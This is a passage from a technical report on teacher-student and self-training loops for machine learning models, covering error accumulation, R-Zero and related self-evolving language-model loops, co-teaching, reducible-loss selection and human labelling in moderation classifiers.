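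*DiffGate* (2026) found a similar result with a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, and Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The two models disagreed almost equally on correct and incorrect maths attempts. On programming problems, they disagreed somewhat more on incorrect attempts. The AUROC was 0.60, meaning that a randomly chosen incorrect attempt had a 60% chance of showing more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct one, compared with 50% for guessing. The largest disagreements were often over ordinary words or variable names, so a loop that mines long answers by token-level disagreement would select many cases because of differences in wording.

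*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Where Does the Teacher's Advantage Live?* (2026) found that the teacher's and student's most likely next tokens differed at only 13.93% of positions, and that the 20% of positions where the models diverged most accounted for 94% of the loss. Training therefore concentrates on a small part of each attempt, and that part may not contain the mistake.

In an extreme case, reported in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026), a student's agreement with its teacher stayed high while its responses became long and repetitive. This happened because the two models used different markers to end a response. Once the repetition had started, the teacher's predictions did not help correct it. Aligning the markers, or leaving them out of the training signal, solved the problem, so the failure had a specific technical cause and isn't typical of distillation.

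A more capable teacher doesn't necessarily help. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Roles, Pathologies, and Regulations* (2026), the strongest of several teachers failed to improve a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Progress depended on whether a teacher's token probabilities distinguished the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. According to *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher can fail at this by giving a low probability to a correct attempt, which trains the student away from a good answer, or by giving a high probability to a wrong one.

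Knowing which attempts failed may still not be enough to correct them. Ma trained students in three ways for 150 steps: on all attempts, on successful attempts only, and on successful attempts with an added term that favored them over failed attempts at the same problem. Final validation accuracy was 76.17%, 75.20% and 76.95%, averaged over two runs each, which is too few to rank the methods. None of the changes consistently reduced agreement within failed attempts. Ma attributes this to the fact that one verdict on a whole attempt doesn't show where the mistake is. A sound step before the mistake and a useless step after it can have the same divergence and the same verdict, so any rule based only on the two must treat those steps alike. Locating the mistake takes further information, such as a correctness label for each step or a test of whether the teacher can still reach the right answer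 from that point.

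## What happens to errors over many rounds?

In the messaging example, the same language model labels the messages in every round, so it makes the same mistakes on a given kind of message however long the loop runs. In many other loops, the student supplies the labels for the next round, or the loop updates the teacher from the student. An error made in one round can then reappear in the next round's labels, and the student trains on it again.

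### Confirmation bias

Researchers who train classifiers on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones call this confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, define it as overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels that the network predicted. They tested it on CIFAR-10, keeping the labels of only 500 or 4,000 training images. The network first trained on those images for ten epochs. For the next 400 epochs, its own probabilities served as soft labels for all the other images. These labels were updated at the end of each epoch, so each epoch was in effect a short round in which the network was its own teacher.

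A soft label has no effect when the network already matches it, so soft labels alone shouldn't make a wrong prediction of 0.6 more confident. But the loss also included a term that favors confident predictions, which pushes wrong predictions towards certainty along with right ones. There were too few trusted labels to counter this, since an average batch of 100 contains only about one of the 500 labelled images.

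Arazo and colleagues tracked the network's confidence in its mistakes with

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{M_t}\sum_{m=1}^{M_t}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{C}\log h_c(x_m)$$

where $M_t$ is the number of images the network gets wrong at epoch $t$, $C$ is the number of classes and $h_c$ is the probability for class $c$. With ten classes, $r_t$ is 2.3 if the network spreads its probability evenly on every mistake, and about 6.1 if it gives one wrong class 99% and splits the rest evenly. With plain pseudo-labelling, $r_t$ rose sharply during training.

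Their remedy is to put at least 16 labelled images in every batch and to train the network with mixup. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same random proportion, so the network rarely sees a completely certain label. The table gives the error on validation images.

| Training | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
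| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

Networks trained on the labelled images alone had test errors of 43.64% with 500 labels and 19.26% with 4,000. Those runs used slightly different settings, so the comparison is rough, but plain pseudo-labelling seems to have helped a network that started with 4,000 labels and harmed one that started with 500. How well the remedy worked also depended on the network. A different architecture with 500 labels still had an error of 29.50% with both parts of the remedy, and Arazo and colleagues found that it had fitted the wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the labelled images. Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and further changes to the images' colors reduced the error to 10.94%.

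### Fixed and updated teachers

Whether errors can build up depends on where the next round's labels come from. As before, let $c$ be the share of the teacher's errors that the student corrects and $n$ the share of the teacher's right answers that it gets wrong. If each student becomes the next teacher, the error rate follows

$$e_{t+1} = e_t(1-c) + (1-e_t)\,n$$

With constant rates, it approaches $n/(n+c)$, whatever the first teacher's error rate was. Suppose the first teacher is wrong on 5% of cases, $c$ is 0.02 and $n$ is 0.01. The first student is wrong on 5.85%, which looks harmless. After ten rounds the figure is 12.4%, and it eventually reaches a third. With $c = 0.4$ and $n = 0.02$, the same loop settles at 4.8%, even if the first teacher was wrong on 20%. (All these rates are invented, and real ones change from round to round.)

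If the teacher stays fixed and each student starts from scratch, the student in the bad case has a 5.85% error rate in every round. A student can still do worse than a fixed teacher, as the losses on rare classes showed, but its extra mistakes never become labels. Drift toward the teacher's errors is also limited, since the student can at most repeat all of them.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, compared a moving-average teacher with a fixed one. In test-time adaptation, a trained model keeps adjusting itself to unlabelled data as they arrive. The usual teacher is a moving average of the student, as in Tang and colleagues' method for microscope slides. Each step multiplies the teacher's old weights by $\beta = 0.999$, and setting $\beta$ to 1 keeps them fixed. Sójka and colleagues ran both teachers on ImageNet-C,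 a set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, once and then 20 times in a row. The consistency loss trains the student to match the teacher's predictions, while the contrastive loss compares internal features of different versions of an image.

| Loss | Teacher | Accuracy, one pass | Accuracy, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Moving average | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Consistency | Fixed | 28.8% | 31.3% |
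| Contrastive | Moving average | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| Contrastive | Fixed | 35.4% | 36.9% |

Without adaptation, the original model scored 18.0%. After one pass, all four adapted versions scored well above that, and the choice of teacher made little difference. The two versions with a moving-average teacher began to decline after the second and third passes, and the one with the consistency loss ended far below the original model. On CCC, another long stream of corrupted images, both moving-average versions fell below the original model's 16.8%, to 1.6% and 5.8%, while the versions with a fixed teacher scored 27.2% and 31.8%.

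Sójka and colleagues attribute the decline to feedback. They write each change in the student's weights as $d_j + \epsilon_j$, where $d_j$ is the step that correct labels would have produced and $\epsilon_j$ is the noise from wrong ones. They also point out that the formula for the teacher's weights after $n$ steps contains the term $\beta^n\theta_0$, where $\theta_0$ is the original weights, and that this term shrinks to zero, so that the teacher loses its anchor. That is a little misleading, because every student in the average also started from $\theta_0$. Combining their two equations gives, for the teacher's weights $\theta^T_n$,

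$$\theta^T_n = \theta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(1-\beta^{\,n-j+1}\right)(d_j+\epsilon_j)$$

The original weights stay in the sum at full strength, and so does almost every old mistake. With $\beta = 0.999$, the teacher receives 0.1% of an update immediately, about 63% after 1,000 steps and more than 99% after 5,000. Averaging therefore delays the student's errors without removing them. It can still cancel random noise, where the $\epsilon_j$ point in different directions, but a systematic error pushes in the same direction each time and accumulates.

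This experiment used no mining, and its contrastive loss doesn't use labels, so it is only indirect evidence about loops that mine hard examples. The fixed teacher also recalculated some normalization statistics for each batch, so it wasn't completely fixed.

### R-Zero, a loop that writes its own questions

Language-model loops often generate the inputs as well as the labels. The best-known example is *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a loop built for mathematics. It starts with two copies of one base model, a questioner and a solver, and no human questions or answers. Each round works as follows.

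1. The questioner writes questions, and the solver, which doesn't change during this step, answers each one ten times.
2. The commonest answer becomes the pseudo-label. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers match it, the questioner's reward is $1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|$, minus a penalty for questions whose wording resembles others in the batch. Reinforcement learning then trains the questioner to earn more reward.
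3. The updated questioner writes 8,000 new questions, and the solver again answers each ten times.
4. A filter keeps the questions on which between three and seven answers match the commonest one.
5. The solver trains on these questions by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

R-Zero is closely related to a loop with a separate teacher, but its solver labels its own training data and so is both student and teacher. The questioner does the mining by learning to produce inputs that are hard for the solver.

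The reward can also spread bad questions. A clear question that gets nine matching answers out of ten earns 0.2. If a question is missing a condition, the solver may fill the gap differently each time and give only five matching answers, which earns the full 1. Ordinary mining only selects from a given pool, but this reward trains the questioner to add more of these flawed questions to the pool.

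With R-Zero, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Two smaller models peaked earlier. The model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked in the first round, and the one with 1.7 billion peaked in the second. All three were still above their starting scores after four rounds.

Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and had every version of the solver answer them. They treated GPT-4o's answers as correct.

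| Questions from | Round-1 solver | Round-2 solver | Round-3 solver | Pseudo-labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| Round 2 | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% | 69.0% |
| Round 3 | 47.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% | 63.0% |

Label accuracy fell by 16 points in three rounds because the questions became harder or less clear. Each row shows that the solver didn't get worse at answering the same questions. Comparing the labels with GPT-4o's answers can't separate the two causes, because GPT-4o also answers ill-posed questions and the comparison treats those answers as correct.

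### Other measurements of label accuracy

*VisPlay* (2025), a similar loop for models that answer questions about images, showed the same pattern. The solver's accuracy on first-round questions rose from 44% to 49%, while the estimated accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 72% to 61%. In *AERO* (2026), majority-vote labels were only 35.06% accurate by the fifth round when checked against answers from DeepSeek-R1. Labels from a different method also became less accurate but remained more accurate than the majority-vote labels.

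Harder questions don't fully explain the drop in label accuracy. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compared three solvers on 200 shared questions per round, with reference answers that people had verified. The solver from a plain loop fell from 83% accuracy in round one to 65% in round five. On the same round-five questions, a solver whose loop had kept a record of the causes of past errors scored 72%, and one whose loop also used a confidence filter during training scored 75%. Because the questions were identical, most of the 10-point gap between the first and third solvers must come from how they had trained, though the 3-point difference between the second and third could be chance with only 200 questions.

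Loops that don't write their own questions seem steadier. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) trained models on existing maths problems with majority-vote labels and tracked the accuracy of the majority answer on AIME25, a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose early and then levelled off, but it kept rising for longer when the reward also favoured varied solutions. AIME25 wasn't in the training data, so this result is closer to the rows of R-Zero's table than to its last column. It shows that the solver was improving, but provides little evidence about the labels on the training problems.

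R-Zero's early gains may also be less dependable than the original results suggest. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *D2Evo*, reran R-Zero with the official code and found no improvement after the first round. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 43.87 to 47.17 in the first round, then was 46.83 in the second and 46.91 in the third. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 1.5 points between the first and third rounds. Scores from their own loop, which bases new questions on human-labelled ones, rose in all three rounds.

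### Why R-Zero collapses

Li and colleagues followed R-Zero for ten rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether 200 questions from each round were valid. A valid question had no missing conditions, contradictions or ambiguous definitions. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. The filter reduced it further to 27.64%, although Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove ill-posed questions. At most 27.64% of the labels in that round's training set could therefore be right answers to well-posed questions.

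To test whether invalid questions harm the solver, Li and colleagues made two training sets of 1,273 questions, with the same 766 valid questions in each. The other 507 were invalid in the original set. In the repaired set, GPT-5.6 Sol had fixed them, keeping the topic and changing the difficulty as little as possible. The base model averaged 46.17 on seven maths benchmarks. Training on the original set raised the average to only 46.54, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.91.

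However, the repaired set also had 507 more usable questions, so the test can't separate the harm done by bad questions from the benefit of having more good ones. A further run on only the 766 valid questions would separate the two.

The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types of problem made up 17% of the solver's training questions in round one and 69% by round five. R-Zero's penalty was meant to prevent this, but it groups questions by shared wording, and it split the most common type in round five into 22 groups. The penalty grows with the size of the group, so rewording a problem was enough to avoid most of it.

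R-Zero's score peaked at 49.10 in round three and fell to 34.60 by round ten, 11.57 points below the base model. By then, the solver's majority answers, which served as labels, were correct on 2.06% of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol judged valid (consistent with 2 of 97), with no credit given for missing or unresolved answers. Yet the share of valid questions had recovered somewhat, to 49.0%. Invalid questions may have started the decline, but they can't explain all of it, because the score kept falling while validity improved.

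### R-Quest

Li and colleagues' own loop, R-Quest, adds checks for validity and novelty. The solver first learns to reject invalid questions. GPT-5.6 Sol labels questions from earlier R-Zero rounds as valid or invalid and answers the valid ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the solver to answer the valid questions and return "invalid" for the rest, with a penalty for rejecting a valid question.

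During the loop, the solver examines each new question nine times. Let $u$ be the share of "invalid" verdicts and $s$ the share of ordinary answers that match the commonest one. The questioner's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 - u & \text{if } u > \tfrac12 \\ g \cdot \min(s,\,1-s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If most verdicts on a question are "invalid", it therefore earns a negative reward, however inconsistent its answers are. The factor $g$ is the novelty check. A frozen copy of the base model compares the question with eight others from the same batch, and $g$ is 0 if any of them has the same kind of task and the same mathematical setup, and 1 otherwise. If a share $p$ of the batch is of the same type, the question passes with probability of about $(1-p)^8$, which is 43% when $p$ is 10% and 6% when it is 30%. Questions that pass both checks still get their labels from the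 solver's majority vote.

R-Quest reached its highest score, 51.92, in round ten, 5.75 points above the base model and 17.32 above R-Zero. Removing the validity check made the loop collapse in the later rounds, while removing the novelty check led to a gentler decline, with scores staying above the base model.

GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than people, judged whether questions were valid throughout. Its labels were used to train the solver to recognize invalid questions, and also to estimate that 94.5% to 97.5% of the questions in R-Quest's later rounds were valid. If GPT-5.6 Sol overlooks a certain kind of flaw, the solver won't learn to reject questions with that flaw, and the estimate will count those questions as valid. The benchmark scores don't depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments in this way, so they are stronger evidence that the loop works.

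The trained check also makes many mistakes. On 297 held-out questions, the round-ten solver rejected 86.36% of the invalid ones, and the average of its accuracies on valid and invalid questions was 72.93%, so it accepted only about 59.5% of the valid ones. A loop that can always write more questions can replace the two in five valid ones it discards, but a loop mining a limited pool of real messages might not be able to.

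### Updating the judge without its own scores

Essays and advice can't be checked the way mathematical answers can, so a loop for such tasks needs a judge to score the responses. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the solver eventually learns every distinction a fixed judge can make, and then has nothing more to learn from it. But a judge that trains on its own scores would reinforce its own biases.

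J-Zero trains the judge on pairs of responses whose order comes from how the loop produced them. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer counts as better than the questioner's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well. In the other, the loop splits a task into parts, has the solver answer each part and combines the results, and this combined answer counts as better than the solver's answer in one go. The judge then minimizes

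$$-\log \sigma\left(J(x,y^+) - J(x,y^-)\right)$$

where $J$ is its score for a response to task $x$, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the supposedly better and worse responses, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls as the judge scores $y^+$ further above $y^-$.

Both orderings usually hold, but not always, so some pairs will probably have the wrong label. But the ordering doesn't depend on the judge's scores, so a bias in the judge can't determine the labels it trains on. J-Zero kept improving through at least ten rounds, while the loops that Chu and colleagues compared it with, including R-Zero, declined after two. The "zero data" in the paper's title needs some qualification, because the judge starts as an existing reward model that has already learned to score responses.

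### A moving-average teacher that improves

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) claims that teacher and student can improve together even when the teacher is a moving average of the student. The model is given only the name of a topic and writes a question, reasoning and an answer. The student then learns by on-policy distillation in which only the teacher has the reasoning and answer in its input.

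The loop keeps a question only if it passes three checks. The model must reach the same answer when it solves the question again without seeing the original solution, and when it solves a paraphrase. The loop then drops the question if all the student's attempts already match that answer. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose by 10.2 points for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model.

MMLU's answers come from outside the loop, so the improvement is real, but the explanation for it is less certain. Sick and colleagues argue that the teacher averages over many steps, so only improvements that persist across batches enter the cycle. But systematic errors also persist across batches. They would pass the first two checks, because a model that is consistently wrong about a question gives the same wrong answer in a fresh attempt and after a paraphrase. The last check removes only questions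 where the student always agrees with the answer, so it favors questions with these wrong answers if the student sometimes gets them right.

### What separates the loops that hold

Label accuracy alone doesn't explain R-Zero's decline. Its labels were 63% accurate in the round of its best score, just before the decline. In R-Quest's tenth round, the solver's majority answer was right on only 54.69% of valid questions, by a strict count, yet the benchmark score was still rising. The two figures come from different judges and different questions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a loop can evidently improve even when many of its labels are wrong. Consistent errors do more damage than scattered ones, and R-Zero had come to train on a few types of problem, where one misunderstanding can produce the same wrong label hundreds of times. This can only be part of the explanation, because R-Quest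 declined just slightly without its novelty check.

Freezing the teacher doesn't always help. Fixed teachers did better in Sójka and colleagues' experiments, but R-Quest and J-Zero both did worse with a frozen judge than with an updated one. In R-Quest, freezing the validity judge lowered the best maths average over five rounds from 51.64 to 49.93. The results probably differ because the updates contain different information. Sójka and colleagues' moving-average teachers absorbed what the student had learned from the teachers' own predictions. R-Quest's solver keeps training on questions that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled, which make up a tenth of its data, and J-Zero's judge learns from orderings that don't depend on its scores. In terms of $c$ and $n$, information from outside the labeller gives the loop a way to correct errors that the labeller would otherwise repeat.

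*False Frontiers* (2026) studied search agents that write questions from source documents. A wrong pseudo-label trains the solver, the solver repeats the error on a new question from the same source, and the loop counts the agreement between label and solver as success. Querying the same model six more times per question, three times with the source and three without, removed only part of this false agreement. The paper proposes dividing the sources into two groups and scoring each group's questions with a solver trained only on the other group.

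Programs can also do part of the labelling. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a model described each image as a structured record, and fixed programs used the record to write questions and compute answers. Human raters found 94% of these answers correct, compared with 76% of majority-vote labels. The average gain for the smallest model grew from 3.18 points to 3.84 over three rounds. The model can still misread the image, but if the record is right, a wrong majority vote can't change the answer. LLM2LLM limits feedback in another way, by writing variants only from seed examples and never from generated ones.

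These comparisons all involve different loops, and most ran for only three to ten rounds, which may be too few. Sójka and colleagues tried a teacher that updated toward the student ten times more slowly than usual. It beat the fixed teacher over 20 passes of ImageNet-C but fell far behind it over 100.

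## Which changes to the loop limit drift?

A loop should drift less if its selection rule picks fewer wrongly labelled cases, if some of the labels come from a source other than the teacher, or if the teacher changes or has less influence. Many remedies that need no human labels work by finding labels that conflict with other labels or with a model's predictions. They remove scattered mistakes well but do little about blind spots, where the wrong labels are consistent with each other.

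### Selecting cases whose labels are probably right

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, did the opposite of mining and trained on the cases with the lowest loss. Neural networks tend to fit patterns that many examples share before they memorize isolated wrong labels, so a case that still has a high loss early in training is more likely to be mislabelled. Co-teaching trains two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. In each batch, each network picks its lowest-loss cases and the other network trains on them. The exchange matters because a network that trained on its own picks would reinforce its own mistakes about which labels to trust. The share of each batch that the networks keep at epoch $T$ is

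$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \min\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\, 1\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the estimated share of wrong labels and $T_k$ is 10. With $\tau = 0.45$, the networks keep almost everything at first and drop 45% of each batch from the tenth epoch on.

Han and colleagues tested this on image datasets after changing some labels at random. They compared it with Decoupling, which trains two networks only on the examples where their predictions differ. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

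| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Decoupling | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all other classes | 76.25% | 80.44% | 82.32% |
| 50%, spread over all other classes | 48.87% | 51.49% | 74.02% |
| 45%, all moved to one other class | 49.50% | 48.80% | 72.62% |

Decoupling failed to pick out correct labels, and when many labels were wrong, it did little better than ordinary training. So disagreement between two models is a poor guide to which labels are right.

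Co-teaching has its own limit. Han and colleagues note that if more than half of the labels in a class move to one other class, no method can recover the right ones without further assumptions. In a blind spot, the share of wrong labels is far higher than half. The teacher may be right on 95% of all messages and still mislabel nearly every joke like the one about the finale. Both networks would then learn early to label such jokes as threats, and co-teaching would keep the mislabeled jokes because their loss is low.

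Co-teaching also depends on a good estimate of $\tau$. On MNIST with 45% wrong labels, accuracy fell from 87.63% to 66.74% when the networks dropped half as many cases. The share of wrong labels among mined cases can rise quickly, as it did in the invented loop, so engineers would have to re-estimate it each round, probably from human labels. A rule that drops high-loss cases also drops threats in recent slang, which are the cases mining is supposed to find.

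### Subtracting the loss that can't be removed

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, kept the search for hard cases but tried to leave out the mislabelled ones. They first train a second model on a held-out set of labelled data. The score of a case $x$ with label $y$ is then

$$L[y \mid x;\, D_t] - L[y \mid x;\, D_{ho}]$$

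where $L[y \mid x; D]$ is the loss on that case for a model trained on $D$, $D_t$ is everything the student has trained on so far, and $D_{ho}$ is the held-out set. The first term is the one used in mining by high student loss. The second estimates how much loss would remain for a model that had learned the task from other data. The student trains on the top-scoring tenth of each large random batch.

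Suppose the student assigns a probability of 0.1 to the correct label of a threat written in slang, for a loss of 2.30. The held-out model was trained on similar slang and assigns the label 0.7, for a loss of 0.36. Subtracting this from the student's loss gives a score of 1.95. The student's loss is also 2.30 on a greeting mislabelled as a threat, but the held-out model assigns that label only 0.05, for a loss of 3.00. The score is −0.69, so the student does not train on the greeting.

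The experiments also show that mining by high loss can fail badly. The table shows final test accuracy with the original labels and after Mindermann and colleagues changed 10% of them at random. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10.

| Data | High student loss | Random selection | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels | 28% | 85% | 91% |
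| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% wrong labels | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| CINIC-10 | 36% | 80% | 83% |
| CINIC-10, 10% wrong labels | 16% | 78% | 82% |

When a tenth of the labels are wrong and the rule selects the tenth of examples with the highest loss, nearly all the selected examples can be mislabelled. Subtracting the second loss removed almost all of the damage.

This protection disappears if the teacher also labelled the held-out set. Mindermann and colleagues derive the score from an identity that follows from Bayes' rule:

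$$\log p(y_{ho} \mid x_{ho};\, D_t \cup (x,y)) - \log p(y_{ho} \mid x_{ho};\, D_t) = L[y \mid x;\, D_t] - L[y \mid x;\, D_{ho}, D_t]$$

The left side is how much better the student would fit the held-out labels $y_{ho}$ after training on the case. The right side is the score before its last term is simplified to save computation. The rule therefore picks the cases that bring the student closest to the held-out labels. If the teacher produced those labels, the rule picks the cases that most increase the student's agreement with the teacher.

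In the messaging example, suppose the student correctly gives the finale joke only a 0.1 probability of being a threat, but the teacher mislabels it as a threat. A held-out model trained on the teacher's labels has learned the same mistake and gives "threat" a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. The joke then scores 2.25, so the rule ranks this mislabeled example above the slang threat. If moderators had labelled the held-out set and the held-out model gave "threat" a probability of 0.1, the joke would score 0.

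Reducible-loss selection can help even when the held-out model and the student share a source of labels. On Clothing-1M, a million web photographs with unreliable labels, the held-out model trained on 10% of the same data, and the student reached 72% accuracy with reducible-loss selection, against 70% with random selection. Presumably many of the label errors were scattered rather than systematic.

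Human labels on the held-out set help only if the set contains enough of the right cases. If the 2,000 seed messages include hardly any jokes of this kind, the held-out model may give "threat" a probability of 0.5, and the mislabelled joke still scores 1.61. The held-out model can be small and fairly inaccurate, but the CIFAR-10 experiments used 25,000 held-out images. *No Train No Gain* (2023), which tested the method on language models, lists the extra computation it requires: training the held-out model, running it over the whole training set to record its losses, and making extra passes to choose each batch. The teacher must also label every candidate first, as with mining by high student loss.

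### Mixing in human examples

R-Zero's labels come from its solver's majority vote, and they became less accurate from round to round. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-Few, a version of the same kind of loop that uses a small set of outside examples, called anchors, in two places.

1. When the questioner writes a question, its prompt includes between zero and five randomly chosen anchors.
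2. The solver trains on anchors as well as generated questions. From both, the loop keeps questions of middling difficulty for the current solver, and the anchors get extra weight in the reward.

Generated questions still get their labels by majority vote. The anchors are a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct's 232,000 questions (about 2,320 or 11,600). The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks and four general ones. SPICE is a loop that writes questions from documents and takes the answers from the text. General-Reasoner trained on all of WebInstruct.

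| Model | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the data, the larger model beat R-Zero by 3.0 points across all nine benchmarks and was slightly ahead of General-Reasoner. The paper's abstract calls the 3.0 points a gain on maths, but the maths gain was 3.4. All nine scores rose, though AMC and GPQA-Diamond accounted for more than half of the total gain. The smaller model did better with SPICE, which uses no anchors, but Yu and colleagues took SPICE's scores from the SPICE paper rather than rerunning it.

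They then removed parts of R-Few one at a time, using the larger model and 5% of the data.

| Version | Maths | General |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Few | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| Questioner not trained by reinforcement learning | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| No warm-up to teach the questioner the output format | 69.1 | 37.9 |
| No selection by difficulty | 69.1 | 38.1 |

According to the paper's text, leaving the questioner untrained lowered performance by 1.9 and 1.0 points, but the table lists drops of 3.0 and 1.5. The smaller figures match the table's row for the warm-up.

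None of these versions removes the anchors, so the ablations don't measure what the anchors contribute. R-Few also has a warm-up stage that R-Zero lacks, and it selects questions differently, so the 3.0 points can't all be credited to the anchors. The clearest evidence is the step from 1% to 5%, which changes only the number of anchors. It added 1.6 points for the larger model and 0.8 for the smaller, but these are single scores without error bars. The results don't include a model trained on the 11,600 anchors alone, which would have been a useful comparison.

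Yu and colleagues call the anchors human-labelled, but they describe WebInstruct as mined from the web and don't report how many of its questions and answers people wrote. The numbers 2,320 and 11,600 are therefore upper limits on the number of human labels. For drift, it matters more that the anchors' answers don't come from the solver.

Yu and colleagues measured the variety and length of the generated questions as signs of drift, but these don't measure drift as this report defines it. R-Zero's variety, measured by distinct word pairs, fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It later recovered only because the questions became extremely long, and longer texts contain more distinct pairs. R-Few's questions stayed stable on both measures. Neither measure shows whether the majority-vote labels were right, and a solver that consistently misunderstands a topic will label questions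 on it wrongly even if their variety and length are stable.

Anchors probably help most with the topics they cover. When Yu and colleagues drew all the anchors from one subject, the largest gains tended to be in that subject, though maths anchors helped in many subjects. So a few hundred human-labelled jokes would probably reduce the messaging service's blind spot more than the same number of random messages, but the engineers would first have to know about the blind spot.

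### Computing the answers with programs

Heakl and colleagues built a loop for questions about images in which fixed programs compute the answers from the model's record of each image. The resulting labels were far more accurate than majority votes, and 94.4% were correct, compared with 82.2% when a model judge chose the answers. Reaching this accuracy meant keeping only 76% of the questions, compared with about 91% for the judge and 92% for majority votes.

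Most of the remaining risk comes from misread images. Before Heakl and colleagues trained the model to read images better, 13.2% of the computed answers were wrong, and training a student on these answers lowered its score from 59.2 to 58.0. With the improved model, the student's score rose to 62.4.

To catch misreadings, a checker looks at the image again and confirms each fact that the program used. Removing the checker lowered the score from 62.4 to 60.9. But the checker has the same weights as the model that wrote the record, so it could repeat that model's misreadings. Heakl and colleagues tested this by changing a number or label in 247 claims, and the checker rejected 244 of them. This shows that the checker doesn't approve everything, but these errors were planted, and the model may be worse at spotting its own misreadings. They also had four other models judge real claims that the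 checker had accepted. At least two of the four rejected 26.7% of the claims about arrows in diagrams and 8.3% of those about chart values, but none about whether an object was present. The other models can be wrong too, so these rejections only suggest that the checker may have made mistakes.

Programs can supply answers only when those answers follow from facts that can be recorded. They can count objects, compare two bars in a chart or test whether code runs correctly. No program can compute whether "I will end you" is banter, because that depends on how people would take the message. The same goes for most moderation decisions, search relevance and essay quality. Having a model write the programs lets them cover slightly more tasks but brings back some of the errors. In Heakl and colleagues' test, only 85.3% of model-written questions matched what their program computed.

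### Sending hard cases to people

Where no program can check a label, the loop can send the mined cases to people and leave the teacher out. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe, learned partly in this way. The content it looks for is rare. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so 10,000 random prompts would contain about two hateful threats. In each round, the current classifier scores a large random sample of real traffic, and the pipeline picks cases for human annotators by three routes:

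- at random, so that part of the training data still resembles ordinary traffic;
- at random among cases with a high score for some category;
- by uncertainty, taking scores closest to 0.5.

Markov and colleagues report that, in the best cases, this found 22 times as much undesired content and improved performance on rare categories by 10 times.

The three routes cover different errors. The high-score route can find harmless messages that the classifier confidently flags. An early version confidently marked the phrase "black women." as hateful, and a rule based on uncertainty would never have selected it. The random route is the only one that can find harmful messages that the classifier confidently scores low, and it finds them only as often as they occur in the data.

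Their work also bears on how far a language model can replace the annotators. Markov and colleagues had a model write twice as many examples as their labelled dataset contained, and counted an example as hateful if its prompt had asked for hateful text. Adding this data made the classifier worse. But they corrected errors like the one above with 69,000 examples made from fixed templates, such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was either a group of people or an object and the label followed from the template. Adding these examples raised the average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

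People make mistakes too, so the pipeline checks their labels. Markov and colleagues split the training data in half, train a model on each half and use it to predict the labels in the other. They flag cases where the prediction contradicts the label, and auditors check a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited labels are wrong, annotators relabel every flagged case. Like co-teaching, this catches isolated mistakes. If the annotators all misread a rule in the same way, both halves contain the mistake, so the models will reproduce it and the check will miss it.

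*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Google Research, August 2025) describes a similar loop. According to the summary by joejoe1313 (2025), a language model first labels a large pool of cases. Clustering then finds where cases labelled positive and negative overlap, and experts label only those confusing cases. The engineers fine-tune the model on the expert labels and repeat the process, using Cohen's kappa to track the model's agreement with the experts.

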